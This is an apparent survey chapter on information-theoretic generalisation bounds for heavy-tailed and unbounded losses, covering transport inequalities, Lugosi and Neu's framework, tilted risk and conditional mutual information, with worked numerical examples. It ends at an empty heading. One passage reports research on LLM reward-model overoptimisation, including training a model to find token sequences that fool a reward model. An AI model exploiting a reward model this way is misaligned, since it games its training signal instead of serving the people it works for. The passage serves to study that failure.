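The squared loss (w − z)² is not Lipschitz in z, because its slope grows with the distance from w. It is smooth in z, which means that its gradient is Lipschitz. If the gradient in z has Lipschitz constant M, then integrating it along the line from a fixed point z0 gives

|l(w,z) − l(w,z0) − g·(z − z0)| ≤ (M/2)‖z − z0‖²,

where g is the gradient at z0. So the loss grows at most quadratically, but it may grow that fast.

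With normal data, the average of the quadratic term's exponential, exp(tM‖Z − m‖²/2), is finite exactly when t < 1/(Mv). Adding the linear term to the exponent does not change this condition, so every smooth loss is sub-exponential under normal data. The squared loss has M = 2, which gives the same threshold 1/(2v) as before.

The point where the CGF becomes infinite depends on M and v, but the quadratic bound on the CGF near zero also depends on the gradient, which smoothness alone does not bound. For the squared loss (w − Z)², we can take σ² = 4v² + 8v(w − m)² and b = 4v. The range of t, which b sets, is then the same for all hypotheses, while σ grows as w moves away from the data mean m.

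In regression, even M varies with the slope w, since the loss (y − wx)² is smooth in (x, y) with M = 2(1 + w²). This is why the range of valid t shrank to zero as the slope grew steeper in the least-squares example.

Talagrand's inequality turns smoothness into a bound on gen directly. Let X have distribution μ_i(w) and Y have distribution μ, and pair them in the way that minimises the average squared distance. Expanding the loss around Y and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality shows that the averages of l(w,X) and l(w,Y) differ by at most

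G_w·W_2(μ_i(w), μ) + (M/2)·W_2(μ_i(w), μ)²,

where G_w² is the average of ‖∇_z l(w,Z)‖² over a fresh example. This step needs only a finite second moment of the data. For normal data, replacing W_2² with 2v times the relative entropy and averaging over the output and the examples gives

|gen| ≤ G√(2v·I(S;W)/n) + Mv·I(S;W)/n,

where G² is the average of G_w² over the outputs.

The bound has a square-root term and a linear term, like the earlier bound for sub-gamma losses. The linear term comes from allowing the gradient to grow. For an L-Lipschitz loss, G is at most L. Because G averages over the algorithm's outputs, a few hypotheses with steep gradients add little to it if the algorithm rarely returns them.

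Suppose an algorithm chooses among 1,000 predictions within distance 1 of the mean, using squared loss and 100 examples, with v = 1. Then G² is at most 8, M = 2, and the bound is 1.05 + 0.14 = 1.19. The sub-exponential parameters above give 1.29. Removing z² from the loss first leaves a term that is linear in z, and therefore Lipschitz, which gives a smaller bound of 0.74.

### Losses that grow faster

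The exponential loss, which some boosting methods minimise, is not smooth in this sense, because its slope grows exponentially. For normal data, e^Z is lognormal, so its CGF is infinite for every positive t. An upper bound on gen is still possible because the loss is non-negative, but the method does not bound |gen|.

When the data are normal and the loss grows like |z|^p with 1 < p < 2, the CGF is finite everywhere but grows faster than t². For example, it grows like 0.84t⁴ when p = 1.5 and v = 1. If p = 2, the CGF is finite only for t below a threshold, and if p > 2, it is infinite for every t > 0.

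The same three losses behave differently when the data have different tails. The table includes the Laplace distribution, whose density is proportional to e^(−|z|/s), and Student's t-distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, which resembles the normal distribution near its centre but has power-law tails.

| Data | \|w − z\| (Lipschitz) | (w − z)² (smooth) | e^z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded | sub-Gaussian | sub-Gaussian | sub-Gaussian |
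| Normal | sub-Gaussian | sub-exponential | all moments finite, no CGF for t > 0 |
| Laplace, scale s | sub-exponential | all moments finite, no CGF for t > 0 | moments below 1/s |
| Student-t, 3 degrees of freedom | moments below 3 | moments below 1.5 | infinite mean |

Each entry describes l(w,Z) for a fixed w. Some of the failures do not affect gen, because subtracting a function of z can remove them, as with the insurer's absolute loss. If the data have exponential tails, the squared loss has no exponential moment, even though all its derivatives in z beyond the second are zero.

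### Student-t data

A Student-t variable with 3 degrees of freedom has variance 3 and exceeds a large x in absolute value with probability about 2.2/x³. It does not satisfy T1(c) for any c, and no other function of relative entropy can replace the square root in that inequality, as with Pareto data.

This matters for gen when each hypothesis's loss depends on a different part of the data, as in the earlier algorithm that picks the largest of k numbers. Its loss −z_j is 1-Lipschitz in z for every hypothesis j. With Student-t numbers and a million hypotheses, gen is about 140, compared with 8.4 for normal data with the same variance.

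The data-side Wasserstein bound remains useful here. By symmetry, swapping a fresh example's largest number with its j-th number gives exactly the distribution of examples for which the algorithm picked hypothesis j. The difference between the two numbers averages gen, and the swap moves the example by √2 times that difference. The bound therefore lies between gen and √2·gen, or between 140 and 198.

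### Transport inequalities without exponential moments

Esposito and Gastpar (2022), in *From Generalisation Error to Transportation-cost Inequalities and Back*, show that relative entropy is only one possible choice in the Bobkov–Götze theorem. Choose any convex measure D(ν) of how far ν is from μ, and let Λ(f) be the largest value of E_ν[f] − D(ν) over all ν. Suppose that Λ(λf) ≤ φ(λ) for every λ > 0. Then, for every ν,

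E_ν[f] ≤ inf over λ > 0 of (D(ν) + φ(λ))/λ.

The converse also holds, because both statements are equivalent to λE_ν[f] − D(ν) ≤ φ(λ) for every λ and ν. If D is relative entropy, then Λ(f) = log E_μ[e^f], and a quadratic φ gives the square-root bound. Generalisation bounds apply this equivalence to the loss under the product distribution, and transport inequalities apply it to all mean-zero 1-Lipschitz functions.

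Other choices of D replace the exponential moment with an ordinary one. The chi-squared divergence is the average under μ of the squared difference between the density ratio and 1:

χ²(ν||μ) = E_μ[(dν/dμ − 1)²].

If every 1-Lipschitz function with mean zero has a second moment of at most c², Esposito and Gastpar obtain

W_1(ν,μ) ≤ c√(2(χ²(ν||μ) + 1)).

This covers Student-t data with 3 degrees of freedom, but the right-hand side is c√2 even when ν = μ, so the resulting limit on gen stays positive for an algorithm that ignores its data. Applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to f − E_μ[f] and dν/dμ − 1 removes the excess:

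W_1(ν,μ) ≤ c√(χ²(ν||μ)).

On the real line, the smallest valid c² is the variance of the data, because any 1-Lipschitz f satisfies Var f(Z) = E[(f(Z) − f(Z'))²]/2 ≤ E[(Z − Z')²]/2 = Var Z, where Z' is an independent copy of Z. For the Student-t data, c = √3.

Esposito and Gastpar also argue for using second moments when a loss is the square of a sub-Gaussian variable with parameter σ. Such a loss is sub-exponential with parameters 4√2σ² and 4σ², and they point out that the square-root bound is no longer valid once the information is large. With these parameters, the threshold is one nat per example, not the 1/(32σ²) that they print. Above it, the sub-exponential bound still holds and grows linearly with the information, so a smooth loss with normal data does not need the chi-squared divergence.

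The chi-squared divergence is at least as large as relative entropy and can be much larger. When the algorithm picks the largest of k numbers, the density ratio is k on the examples that lead to hypothesis j and zero elsewhere, so the divergence is k − 1 while the mutual information is log k. For a million hypotheses and Student-t data, the Cauchy–Schwarz argument gives an upper bound on gen of √(3 × 999,999), or about 1,732, while the actual value is 140.

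## What can be proved when the loss is heavy-tailed?

Without an exponential moment, no function of the mutual information alone can bound |gen|, as the example of the algorithm that sometimes picks the largest of k numbers showed. Useful bounds are still possible, but some hold in one direction only, and some need a stricter measure of dependence or an assumption about the training losses. Others apply only to a training objective that limits the effect of outliers.

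Throughout, p is the order of the highest moment of the loss that we assume to be finite.

### Upper bounds for non-negative losses

A heavy upper tail makes the average of e^(λl) infinite for every λ > 0. But most loss functions are nonnegative, so the average of e^(−λl) is at most 1, and an upper bound on gen needs only this second average.

For x ≥ 0, e^(−x) is at most 1 − x + x²/2. Put x = λl(W',Z'), take expectations and use log(1 + u) ≤ u. With M = E[l(W',Z')²], this gives

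log E exp(−λl(W',Z')) ≤ −λE[l(W',Z')] + λ²M/2.

The Donsker–Varadhan formula, applied to −λl and the pair (W,Z_i), then yields

E[l(W',Z')] − E[l(W,Z_i)] ≤ I(W;Z_i)/λ + λM/2.

Choosing the best λ and averaging over the examples, we get

gen ≤ (1/n) Σ_i √(2M·I(W;Z_i)) ≤ √(2M·I(S;W)/n).

This is the sub-Gaussian bound with M in place of σ². M includes the square of the average loss, so it can be much larger than the variance V of l(W',Z'). Bernstein's inequality removes most of this excess. A non-negative loss with mean m is never more than m below its mean, and the same steps then give

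gen ≤ √(2V·I(S;W)/n) + m·I(S;W)/(3n).

Suppose each of a million hypotheses has its own independent Pareto losses with index 3 and minimum 1, and the training set has 1,000 examples. Here V = 0.75, m = 1.5 and the information is at most 13.8. If an algorithm picks the hypothesis with the smallest average loss, gen is at most 0.15. If it picks the one with the largest average instead, the training risk exceeds the population risk by the 1.35 calculated earlier. This gap is larger because one enormous loss can make an average far too high, whereas no loss is below 1, so no single loss can lower the average much.

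A bound in the opposite direction requires the average of e^(λl), which is infinite. Rewards that are unbounded above have the same problem, because the loss is then −r. An algorithm that looks for high rewards benefits from those rare extreme values. If rewards have an upper limit R and a heavy lower tail, the loss R − r is non-negative and the upper bound applies.

### Losses without a variance

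The argument also works for 1 < p ≤ 2. For x ≥ 0,

e^(−x) ≤ 1 − x + x^p/p,

because the two sides agree at zero and the right-hand side has the larger slope: 1 − e^(−x) is at most the smaller of 1 and x, which is at most x^(p−1). Write M_p for E[l(W',Z')^p]. The limit on each term becomes I(W;Z_i)/λ + λ^(p−1)M_p/p, and the best λ gives

gen ≤ M_p^(1/p) · (p·I(S;W)/((p−1)n))^((p−1)/p).

If the information stays bounded, this shrinks like n^(−(p−1)/p), which is 1/√n for p = 2 and n^(−1/3) for p = 1.5.

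A bound that depends only on M_p and the information can't shrink faster than n^(−(p−1)/p). Suppose two independent hypotheses each have loss n^(1/p) with probability 1/n on each example and zero otherwise, so that M_p = 1. Each hypothesis has one large loss in the training set on average, and the algorithm picks the one with fewer. The chosen hypothesis has about 0.48 large losses on average, so gen is about 0.52·n^(−(p−1)/p), while the information is at most log 2. For p = 1.5, gen is about 0.52·n^(−1/3) and the bound is 1.28·n^(−1/3).

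These rates can be very slow. If a million hypotheses have Pareto losses with index 1.5 and minimum 1, the best choice of p bounds gen by about 2.4 with 1,000 examples and 0.40 with a million. The mean loss is 3, and gen cannot exceed this because the training risk is not negative.

It helps to subtract the smallest loss that any hypothesis achieves on an example, inf_w l(w,z), before applying the bound. This does not change gen, and the loss remains non-negative. For the insurer with squared loss and predictions between 0 and 10, the remaining loss grows only linearly in the claim, so its moments of order below 1.5 are finite and the bound applies.

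### Clipping and the training losses

A bound in both directions is possible if the losses also have a finite moment under the joint distribution of output and data. Split the loss at a level B into min(l,B) and the excess above B. Apply the Donsker–Varadhan formula to the clipped part with λ = 1/B. Let M_p now bound the p-th moment under both distributions, with p ≤ 2. The clipped part contributes at most

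B·I(W;Z_i) + (e − 2)M_p·B^(1−p)

to the amount by which the training loss exceeds the population risk. The excess above B contributes at most a constant times M_p·B^(1−p). For p = 2 the constant is 1/4, and choosing B = √(M_2/I(W;Z_i)) gives

−gen ≤ 2√(M_2·I(S;W)/n).

For smaller p the same steps give the rate n^(−(p−1)/p) again. The algorithm that occasionally picks the largest of k Pareto variables doesn't contradict this, because the second moment of its training losses grows without limit as k increases. The assumption is about the algorithm as well as the data, but the average of l(W,Z_i)² over the training set gives some evidence of whether it holds.

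*Generalization Bounds Under Heavy-Tailed Losses* (Aminian, 2026) proves uniform, information-theoretic and PAC-Bayesian bounds under a bounded (1+ε)-th moment, with ε between 0 and 1. The rate is n^(−ε/(1+ε)), the same as above with p = 1 + ε, and the paper applies the bounds to the Gibbs algorithm and noisy iterative training. The moment condition concerns only the data distribution. When dependence is measured by mutual information, this condition can give an upper bound on gen for non-negative losses, but the largest-of-k example rules out a bound on |gen|.

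Bounds on gen concern an average over training sets. PAC-Bayesian bounds hold with probability at least 1 − β over the training set, for the average risk of a hypothesis drawn from the output distribution. They measure dependence by the relative entropy between this distribution and a reference distribution fixed before seeing the data. Rodríguez-Gálvez, Rivasplata and colleagues (2024), in *A note on generalization bounds for losses with finite moments*, derive such bounds by a truncation method from Pierre Alquier's 2006 thesis. For a non-negative loss whose p-th moment is at most m_p for every hypothesis, clipping at B costs at most m_p/((p−1)B^(p−1)), and a standard bound covers the rest. The best B gives

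population risk ≤ κ·(clipped training risk) + (p/(p−1))·m_p^(1/p)·(γC/n)^((p−1)/p).

Here γ > 1 can be chosen freely, κ = γ log(γ/(γ−1)), and C is 1.1 times the relative entropy plus a term that grows only with the logarithms of n and 1/β.

Unlike the earlier rates, this one keeps improving beyond p = 2 and approaches 1/n as p grows. But κ is always above 1. At γ = e/(e−1), a value the paper uses, κ is 1.58, so the bound adds the fast-shrinking term to 1.58 times the training risk. A larger γ brings κ closer to 1 but enlarges the second term. The improvement therefore matters mainly when the training risk is close to zero.

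The paper also gives a version that sets losses above B to zero instead of clipping them, with the same constant p/(p−1). Zeroing them lowers the expected loss by at most m_p/B^(p−1). For p > 2, the derivation supports a constant of 2, which is larger than the stated p/(p−1).

When only the variance is known, earlier PAC-Bayesian bounds contain 1/β, where β is the failure probability, while the new ones contain log(1/β). With variance 1, 10,000 examples, β = 0.025, a training risk of 0.025 and a chi-squared divergence of 200, a bound by Alquier and Benjamin Guedj limits the population risk to 0.92, and the variance bound of Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues limits it to 0.17. The variance in their bound should cover randomness in both the hypothesis and the example. Their paper instead uses the largest loss variance of any single hypothesis, which omits the differences in population risk between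 hypotheses.

Another approach uses algorithmic stability, which measures how much the output changes when one training example changes. In *Stability beyond Bounded Differences*, Lei, Bonnerjee and colleagues develop a stability framework that requires only a finite p-th moment.

### Stronger measures of dependence

Mutual information averages the logarithm of the density ratio between the joint and product distributions. A region where the ratio is a million therefore contributes only 13.8 times its probability under the joint distribution, even if the loss there is enormous. Hölder's inequality shows how much more weight a bound must give such regions when the loss is heavy-tailed.

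Let ρ be the density ratio for the pair (W,Z_i), and let l̄(w,z) = l(w,z) − L_μ(w). Write ‖X‖_p for (E|X|^p)^(1/p) under the product distribution. The i-th term of gen is the average of (1 − ρ)l̄ under this distribution, so its absolute value is at most

‖ρ − 1‖_q · ‖l̄‖_p, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

The smaller p is, the larger q must be. For example, p = 4 requires q = 4/3, p = 2 requires q = 2, and p = 1.25 requires q = 5. No weaker condition on ρ is enough for every loss with a finite p-th moment. If the p-th moment of the loss is infinite, some density ratio with a finite q-th moment makes the mean loss infinite.

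When an algorithm chooses the best of k equally likely hypotheses using a single example, ‖ρ − 1‖_q is about k^(1/p). For a million hypotheses, the norm is about 32 if p = 4, 1,000 if p = 2 and 63,000 if p = 1.25. The mutual information is 13.8 nats for every p.

### The theorem of Lugosi and Neu

Lugosi and Neu place these trade-offs in one framework. Let h(Q) be a convex function that measures how far a distribution Q of hypotheses is from the output's marginal distribution P_W, with h(P_W) = 0. Let H be the average of h(P_{W|S}) over training sets S. If h is relative entropy, H is the mutual information.

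The function h is a-strongly convex with respect to a norm ‖·‖ if, at every Q, it exceeds each of its tangents at any Q' by at least (a/2)‖Q − Q'‖². The dual norm ‖f‖_* is the largest amount by which the average of f can differ between two distributions at distance 1 or less. Then

|gen| ≤ √(4H·E[‖l̄(·,Z)‖_*²] / (a·n)).

The proof adds the training examples one at a time. Let Φ(f) be the largest value of E_P[f] − H(P) over a set of joint distributions P that contains the real one. Then, for any real η, −η·gen is at most H(P) + Φ(f), where P is the real distribution and f is η times the average of the centred losses l̄(w,Z_i).

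Adding the i-th example changes Φ by a first-order term and a second-order term. The first-order term is at most zero, because l̄ has mean zero and, under some maximising distribution for the first i − 1 examples, the output is independent of Z_i. By strong convexity, the second-order term is at most η²E[‖l̄(·,Z)‖_*²]/(a·n²). Summing over the n examples gives a bound of η²E[‖l̄(·,Z)‖_*²]/(a·n), and choosing the best η gives the theorem.

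A shorter argument covers one example at a time. For each value z of Z_i, the average of l̄(W,z) changes by at most ‖l̄(·,z)‖_* times the distance between P_{W|Z_i=z} and P_W, and strong convexity limits this distance to √(2h/a). The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

|gen| ≤ (1/n) Σ_i √(2·E[h(P_{W|Z_i})]·E[‖l̄(·,Z)‖_*²]/a).

Lugosi and Neu mention this version without proof and omit a necessary factor of 2. Suppose the data are one fair coin flip, 1 or −1, the output equals the flip with probability 0.6, and the loss is −wz. Then gen is 0.2, but the printed formula gives 0.142. With the factor of 2, it gives 0.201.

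**Mutual information with an envelope.** Relative entropy is 1-strongly convex in the total variation norm, whose dual is the largest absolute value of a function. Their Corollary 4 is therefore

|gen| ≤ √(4·I(S;W)·E[sup_w l̄(w,Z)²] / n).

The supremum is inside the expectation, so the bound allows heavy tails if a single random variable with a finite second moment, the envelope, dominates the losses of all hypotheses. For a fixed example, only the range of the loss over hypotheses matters. If R(z) is the largest loss on z minus the smallest, then Hoeffding's bound for variables in an interval gives

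|gen| ≤ √(E[R(Z)²]·I(S;W)/(2n)).

Suppose lines with slopes between −1 and 1 predict y from x with absolute loss, and x has a Student-t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom. Then R is at most 2|x|, and E[R²] is at most 12. With 1,000 candidate slopes and 10,000 examples, |gen| is at most 0.064. This holds however heavy the tails of the noise are, provided the noise has a finite mean.

A bound based on the envelope can also be much looser than one based on the sub-Gaussian condition. If the hypotheses are unit vectors in 10,000 dimensions, the data are standard normal and the loss is the inner product, then σ = 1 but the envelope has second moment 10,000, so the bound in Corollary 4 is 141 times larger than the 2017 bound. Corollary 4 is also loose when an algorithm picks the largest of a million Pareto variables with index 3, where it gives a bound of about 1,200 and the actual gap is 134.

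**Norms of the density ratio.** In Corollary 5 the dependence measure is a norm of ρ − 1, where ρ now refers to the whole training set. (Lugosi and Neu write p and q the other way round.) For losses with p ≥ 2 moments the bound shrinks like 1/√n. For 1 < p ≤ 2 it is

|gen| ≤ 2p·‖ρ − 1‖_q·‖l̄‖_p / n^(1−1/p).

The rate reflects how fast averages of heavy-tailed variables converge. Bengt von Bahr and Carl-Gustav Esseen proved in 1965 that, for p between 1 and 2, the p-th absolute moment of a sum of n independent mean-zero variables is at most twice the sum of their p-th absolute moments. The average of n centred losses therefore has L^p norm at most 2^(1/p)·‖l̄‖_p/n^(1−1/p). Applying Hölder's inequality to this average proves the corollary with 2^(1/p) in place of 2p.

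The bound is two-sided and assumes no finite moment under the joint distribution. But it requires ‖ρ − 1‖_q to be finite, which is a stronger condition for larger q. Lugosi and Neu leave open whether their method can give high-probability bounds.

### Change of measure for rare events

High-probability bounds need a limit on P(E), the probability of a bad event under the joint distribution, in terms of its probability Q(E) under the product distribution. Liu, Fan and Gündüz (2026), in *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds*, derive such limits from the data processing inequality, which says that no processing of an outcome can increase a divergence. They reduce the outcome to a single bit, whether E happened, and compare the two resulting coin flips. For the chi-squared divergence this gives

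P(E) ≤ Q(E) + √(Q(E)(1 − Q(E))·χ²(P||Q)).

Suppose an event E has probability one in a million under Q, and P has density e with respect to Q on a set of Q-probability 1/e and density zero elsewhere. The relative entropy of P with respect to Q is 1, and the chi-squared divergence is 1.72. The relative entropy alone implies that P(E) is at most 0.095, while the chi-squared divergence implies that it is at most 0.0013.

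Another of their inequalities is P(E) ≤ γQ(E) + E_γ(P||Q), where E_γ averages the amount by which the density ratio exceeds γ. It follows directly from the definition of E_γ and improves on a standard lemma that uses only the probability that the ratio exceeds γ.

These steps need no assumption about the loss's tails, which affect only Q(E). Liu and colleagues assume sub-Gaussian losses to bound Q(E). If instead each hypothesis's loss has variance at most V, Chebyshev's inequality gives Q(E) ≤ V/(nη²), where E is the event that the two risks differ by at least η. The probability of E under the joint distribution is then at most V/(nη²) + √(V·χ²/(nη²)).

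### Sub-Weibull losses

Some heavy-tailed losses have much lighter tails than a power law. A variable is sub-Weibull with index θ if, for some K, it exceeds t in absolute value with probability at most 2exp(−(t/K)^θ). Setting θ = 2 gives sub-Gaussian tails, and θ = 1 gives exponential ones. When θ < 1, all ordinary moments are finite, but exponential moments may be infinite. Lognormal and power-law variables have tails too heavy to be sub-Weibull for any θ.

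Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, match the dependence measure to the tail. In place of the average of log ρ, they use

I_θ = E[(log(ρ + A))^(1/θ)],

where the expectation is under the joint distribution and A is a constant. For every r ≥ 0 their main inequality is

E_P[r] ≤ 2^(1/θ)·I_θ + E_Q[exp(r^θ)].

This follows from comparing r^θ with 2log(ρ + A) at each outcome. If r^θ is smaller, then ρr is at most 2^(1/θ)·ρ·(log(ρ + A))^(1/θ). If r^θ is larger, then ρ is below exp(r^θ/2), and a large enough A ensures that r is too, so ρr is at most exp(r^θ). For θ = 1/2, A = 75 is enough.

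Scaling each variable so that the exponential average is at most 2 gives a bound for an algorithm that selects one of k sub-Weibull variables:

E|X_W| ≤ K(2^(1/θ)·I_θ + 2),

where K is the largest scale that any of the variables needs. The bound grows at the right speed. If an algorithm picks the largest of k independent variables, I_θ is about (log k)^(1/θ), and so is the average maximum.

The constants are much worse. For a million Weibull variables with θ = 1/2, for which K = 4, the average maximum is 209 but the bound is about 3,060. For an algorithm that ignores the data, the average is 2 but the bound is 308, because I_θ is not zero under independence. The bound also has no factor that shrinks with n. Sub-Weibull losses have finite variance, so the chi-squared version of Hölder's inequality avoids both problems, though the chi-squared divergence can be far larger.

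Zhang and colleagues also bound I_θ by a power of the Rényi information of order α > 1, (1/(α−1))·log E[ρ^(α−1)], plus a constant. They test a multiscale version, which adds up the information revealed at successively finer resolutions, on a random function on a circle defined by two Weibull variables with θ = 1/2. The algorithm returns the function's best point with probability ε and otherwise a random perturbation. The ordinary information is infinite, and a bound based only on the size of the space is 832. The multiscale bound is finite but hardly responds to the dependence. It falls from 71.93 to 71.09 as ε goes from 1/20 to 1/400, while the true value falls from 0.18 to 0.009.

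Their main application is fine-tuning language models with a reward model, a network trained to predict which answers people prefer. Standard methods maximise reward subject to a limit on the relative entropy from the original model. The optimal model reweights answers by e^(r/λ), so it does not exist if the reward r has a heavy upper tail, as with Breuer and Csiszár's worst-case model. Under a Rényi limit, the weight is proportional to (r − t)^(1/(α−1)) above a threshold t and zero below it, so it grows only like a power of the reward. A model that samples N answers and keeps the best has a density ratio of at most N relative to the original model, so its Rényi divergence from that model is at most log N.

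In one experiment, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model was fine-tuned for up to 1,500 steps against a small reward model and scored by a stronger one on 128 held-out prompts. Raising the size of the rewards to the power 6, 8 or 10 created heavy tails. With relative entropy, the score from the stronger reward model rose and then collapsed as the policy moved away from the original, whereas with Rényi divergences of order 2 to 10 it rose and levelled off.

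In a second experiment, a model was trained to find token sequences that fool an 8-billion-parameter reward model, and the pattern was the same for orders 2 and 4. The paper reports these results as curves. All runs used the same penalty coefficient, but Rényi divergence of order above 1 is never smaller than relative entropy, so part of its advantage may come from a stronger penalty rather than from sensitivity to tails.

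### Changing the training objective

Training on a different objective can remove the problem at its source. Aminian, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization and Robustness of the Tilted Empirical Risk*, study

−(1/t)·log((e^(−t·l(w,Z_1)) + ... + e^(−t·l(w,Z_n)))/n),

with t > 0. As t goes to zero, this tilted risk becomes the ordinary training risk. For positive t it gives less weight to large losses. Replacing one example's loss by an infinite one raises the tilted risk to at most (1/t)·log(n/(n−1)) above the tilted risk of the other n − 1 examples. With n = 1,000 and t = 1/√n, this is 0.032.

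Even with unlimited data, the tilted risk underestimates the population risk, by at most t^(p−1)M_p/p according to the inequality for e^(−x) used earlier. Random fluctuations are easier to control than before because e^(−tl) lies between 0 and 1, but dividing by t magnifies them. At t = n^(−1/p), the bias and the fluctuations are both of order n^(−(p−1)/p).

The theorem bounds the difference between population risk and tilted training risk from above and below, in terms of I(S;W). It still assumes a bounded moment under the joint distribution. Some such condition is necessary when n = 1, because the tilted risk is then just the loss on the single example.

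The theorem also requires a minimum sample size. If κ bounds the p-th root of the relevant moment, the stated condition for the rate contains the factor e^(2κ), which is about 22,000 when κ = 5. Measuring the loss in units of κ reduces this factor to e², about 7.4, so much of the requirement comes from the scale of the loss.

For a Gibbs algorithm that uses the tilted risk, Aminian and colleagues get the faster rate n^(−(p−1)), which is 1/n when the variance is finite. But the inverse temperature must stay fixed, so the algorithm does not concentrate on the best hypotheses as n grows.

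Other methods estimate each hypothesis's risk robustly and then minimise the estimate. Fang, Li and Samorodnitsky, in *Empirical Risk Minimization for Losses without Variance*, do this for data with a finite (1+ε)-th moment but infinite variance. Holland's *PAC-Bayes under potentially heavy tails* (2019) uses a robust risk estimate to prove a PAC-Bayesian bound when the first three moments are finite, and derives an output distribution that minimises the bound.

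The table compares the main bounds, with the dependence measure held fixed as n grows.

| Bound | Condition on the loss | Dependence measure | Rate in n | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided argument, 1 < p ≤ 2 | non-negative, p-th moment under the product distribution | mutual information | n^(−(p−1)/p) | gen from above |
| Clipping, 1 < p ≤ 2 | non-negative, p-th moment under joint and product distributions | mutual information | n^(−(p−1)/p) | both |
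| Lugosi and Neu, Corollary 4 | envelope with a second moment | mutual information | n^(−1/2) | both |
| Lugosi and Neu, Corollary 5, p ≥ 2 | p-th moment | q-norm of ρ − 1, q ≤ 2 | n^(−1/2) | both |
| Lugosi and Neu, Corollary 5, 1 < p ≤ 2 | p-th moment | q-norm of ρ − 1, q ≥ 2 | n^(−(p−1)/p) | both |
| Zhang and colleagues | sub-Weibull | I_θ or Rényi information | none | both |
| Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues | non-negative, p-th moment for every hypothesis | relative entropy to a reference | n^(−(p−1)/p), plus κ > 1 times the training risk | population risk from above, high probability |
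| Aminian and colleagues, 1 < p ≤ 2 | non-negative, moments under joint and product distributions | mutual information | n^(−(p−1)/p) | both, for the tilted risk |

Aminian and colleagues tested the tilted risk on logistic regression with 1,000 training examples and added outliers in proportions from 0.1% to 70%. They compared ordinary training with the best tilt from a grid search and with a tilt that minimises their bound in the limit of large n. They averaged each result over three runs.

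With normally distributed outliers at 35%, the population risk was 0.30 for ordinary training, 0.16 for the grid search and 0.20 for the theoretical choice. At 52.5%, the risks were 0.28, 0.11 and 0.14. The differences were much smaller with Pareto outliers, where ordinary training had a risk between 0.01 and 0.03 and the theoretical choice had a risk of 0.01 throughout.

The experiment tests resistance to contaminated data. The tilts it selected, between 0.5 and 5, are far above the value of about 0.03 that t = 1/√n gives for 1,000 clean examples. A strong tilt protects against outliers but increases the bias, so the best setting depends on how much of the data is contaminated.

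## Does comparing the training data with a ghost sample remove the tail condition?

The 2017 proof compares the real pair of data and output with a pair in which the data are a fresh draw from μ, so heavy tails in μ make the exponential moment in the proof infinite. Steinke and Zakynthinou instead compare the training examples with n further examples and treat all 2n values as known, so that only the choice of which examples the algorithm trained on is random. This keeps the information term finite and removes the exponential moment, but their proof still needs a moment condition at another step, which later papers try to weaken.

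### The supersample

The supersample Z̃ consists of 2n examples drawn independently from μ and arranged in n pairs. For each pair, a fair coin U_i determines which example is used for training. The other is a ghost example, used only in the analysis. The chosen examples have the same distribution as an ordinary training set, so gen does not change.

The conditional mutual information (CMI), I(W;U|Z̃), is the mutual information between the output and the coin flips for a fixed supersample, averaged over supersamples. It measures how well someone who has all 2n examples could tell from the output which ones the algorithm used. The n coins have entropy n log 2, so the CMI is at most n log 2.

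With n = 3 and the pairs (2, 9), (4, 5) and (7, 3), the coins can produce eight training sets. If the algorithm returns the mean, all eight outputs are different, so the output determines every coin and the information is 3 log 2, or 2.08 nats. If it returns the median, the output is 3, 4, 5 or 7, each for two of the eight training sets, and the information is log 4, or 1.39 nats.

The difference grows with n. For continuous data, the mean always reveals every coin, so its CMI is n log 2. For odd n, the median is one of the 2n examples, so its CMI is at most log(2n). With 101 examples, the CMI is 70.0 nats for the mean and at most 5.3 nats for the median, although I(S;W) is infinite for both. More generally, Steinke and Zakynthinou show that the CMI is at most k log(2n) if the output depends only on k training examples that the algorithm selects.

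The CMI is also never larger than I(S;W). The output depends on the supersample and the coins only through the training set, so the chain rule for mutual information gives

I(S;W) = I(W;Z̃) + I(W;U|Z̃).

### Coin flips in place of data

Let Z_{i,0} and Z_{i,1} be the two examples in pair i, and let D_i(w) = l(w,Z_{i,1}) − l(w,Z_{i,0}). Let ε_i be 1 if the algorithm trains on Z_{i,0} and −1 if it trains on Z_{i,1}. Then ε_iD_i(W) is the ghost loss minus the training loss. The ghost is independent of W, so its expected loss is the expected population risk, and

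gen = E[(1/n) Σ_i ε_iD_i(W)].

Now fix the supersample and apply the Donsker–Varadhan formula to the output and the coins. For every real t,

(t/n) E[Σ_i ε_iD_i(W)] ≤ I(W;U) + log E exp((t/n) Σ_i ε'_iD_i(W)),

where the signs ε'_i come from fresh coins that are independent of W, and every term refers to the fixed supersample. For a given hypothesis w, the D_i(w) are now fixed numbers and only the signs are random. For any number s,

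E exp(sε'_i) = (e^s + e^(−s))/2 ≤ e^(s²/2).

This is Hoeffding's lemma for a fair coin. It holds however large s is, so this step of the proof needs no assumption about the data. Multiplying the bounds for the n coins shows that the exponential average for each w is at most exp(t² Σ_i D_i(w)²/(2n²)).

The assumption enters because W is random and D_i(w) may be unbounded as w varies. Suppose there is a function Δ with

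|l(w,z_1) − l(w,z_2)| ≤ Δ(z_1,z_2) for every hypothesis w.

Replacing D_i(w)² by Δ² and averaging over supersamples gives t·gen ≤ CMI + t²E[Δ(Z,Z')²]/(2n). The best t then gives Steinke and Zakynthinou's theorem,

|gen| ≤ √((2/n)·CMI·E[Δ(Z,Z')²]).

A second moment is enough because this proof takes the logarithm for each supersample separately before it averages over the data, so only the square of the loss difference is left to average. The 2017 proof averages an exponential over the data first and then takes the logarithm.

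Setting Δ(z_1,z_2) = sup_w |l(w,z_1)| + sup_w |l(w,z_2)| gives the simpler version

|gen| ≤ √((8/n)·CMI·E[sup_w l(w,Z)²]),

whose condition resembles the envelope in Lugosi and Neu's Corollary 4. For non-negative losses the difference of two losses is at most the larger one, so the 8 can be a 4.

For a loss between 0 and 1, Δ = 1 and the CMI bound is √(2·CMI/n). The 2017 bound is √(I(S;W)/(2n)), so the CMI bound is smaller only if the CMI is less than a quarter of I(S;W). When the hospital chooses among 1,000 fixed cut-offs, the CMI bound is 0.037 and the 2017 bound is 0.0186. But if the hospital places the cut-off at one of the observed marker levels, I(S;W) is infinite, while the CMI is at most log 20,000, or 9.90, and the CMI bound on |gen| is 0.044.

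### Where the new condition helps and where it fails

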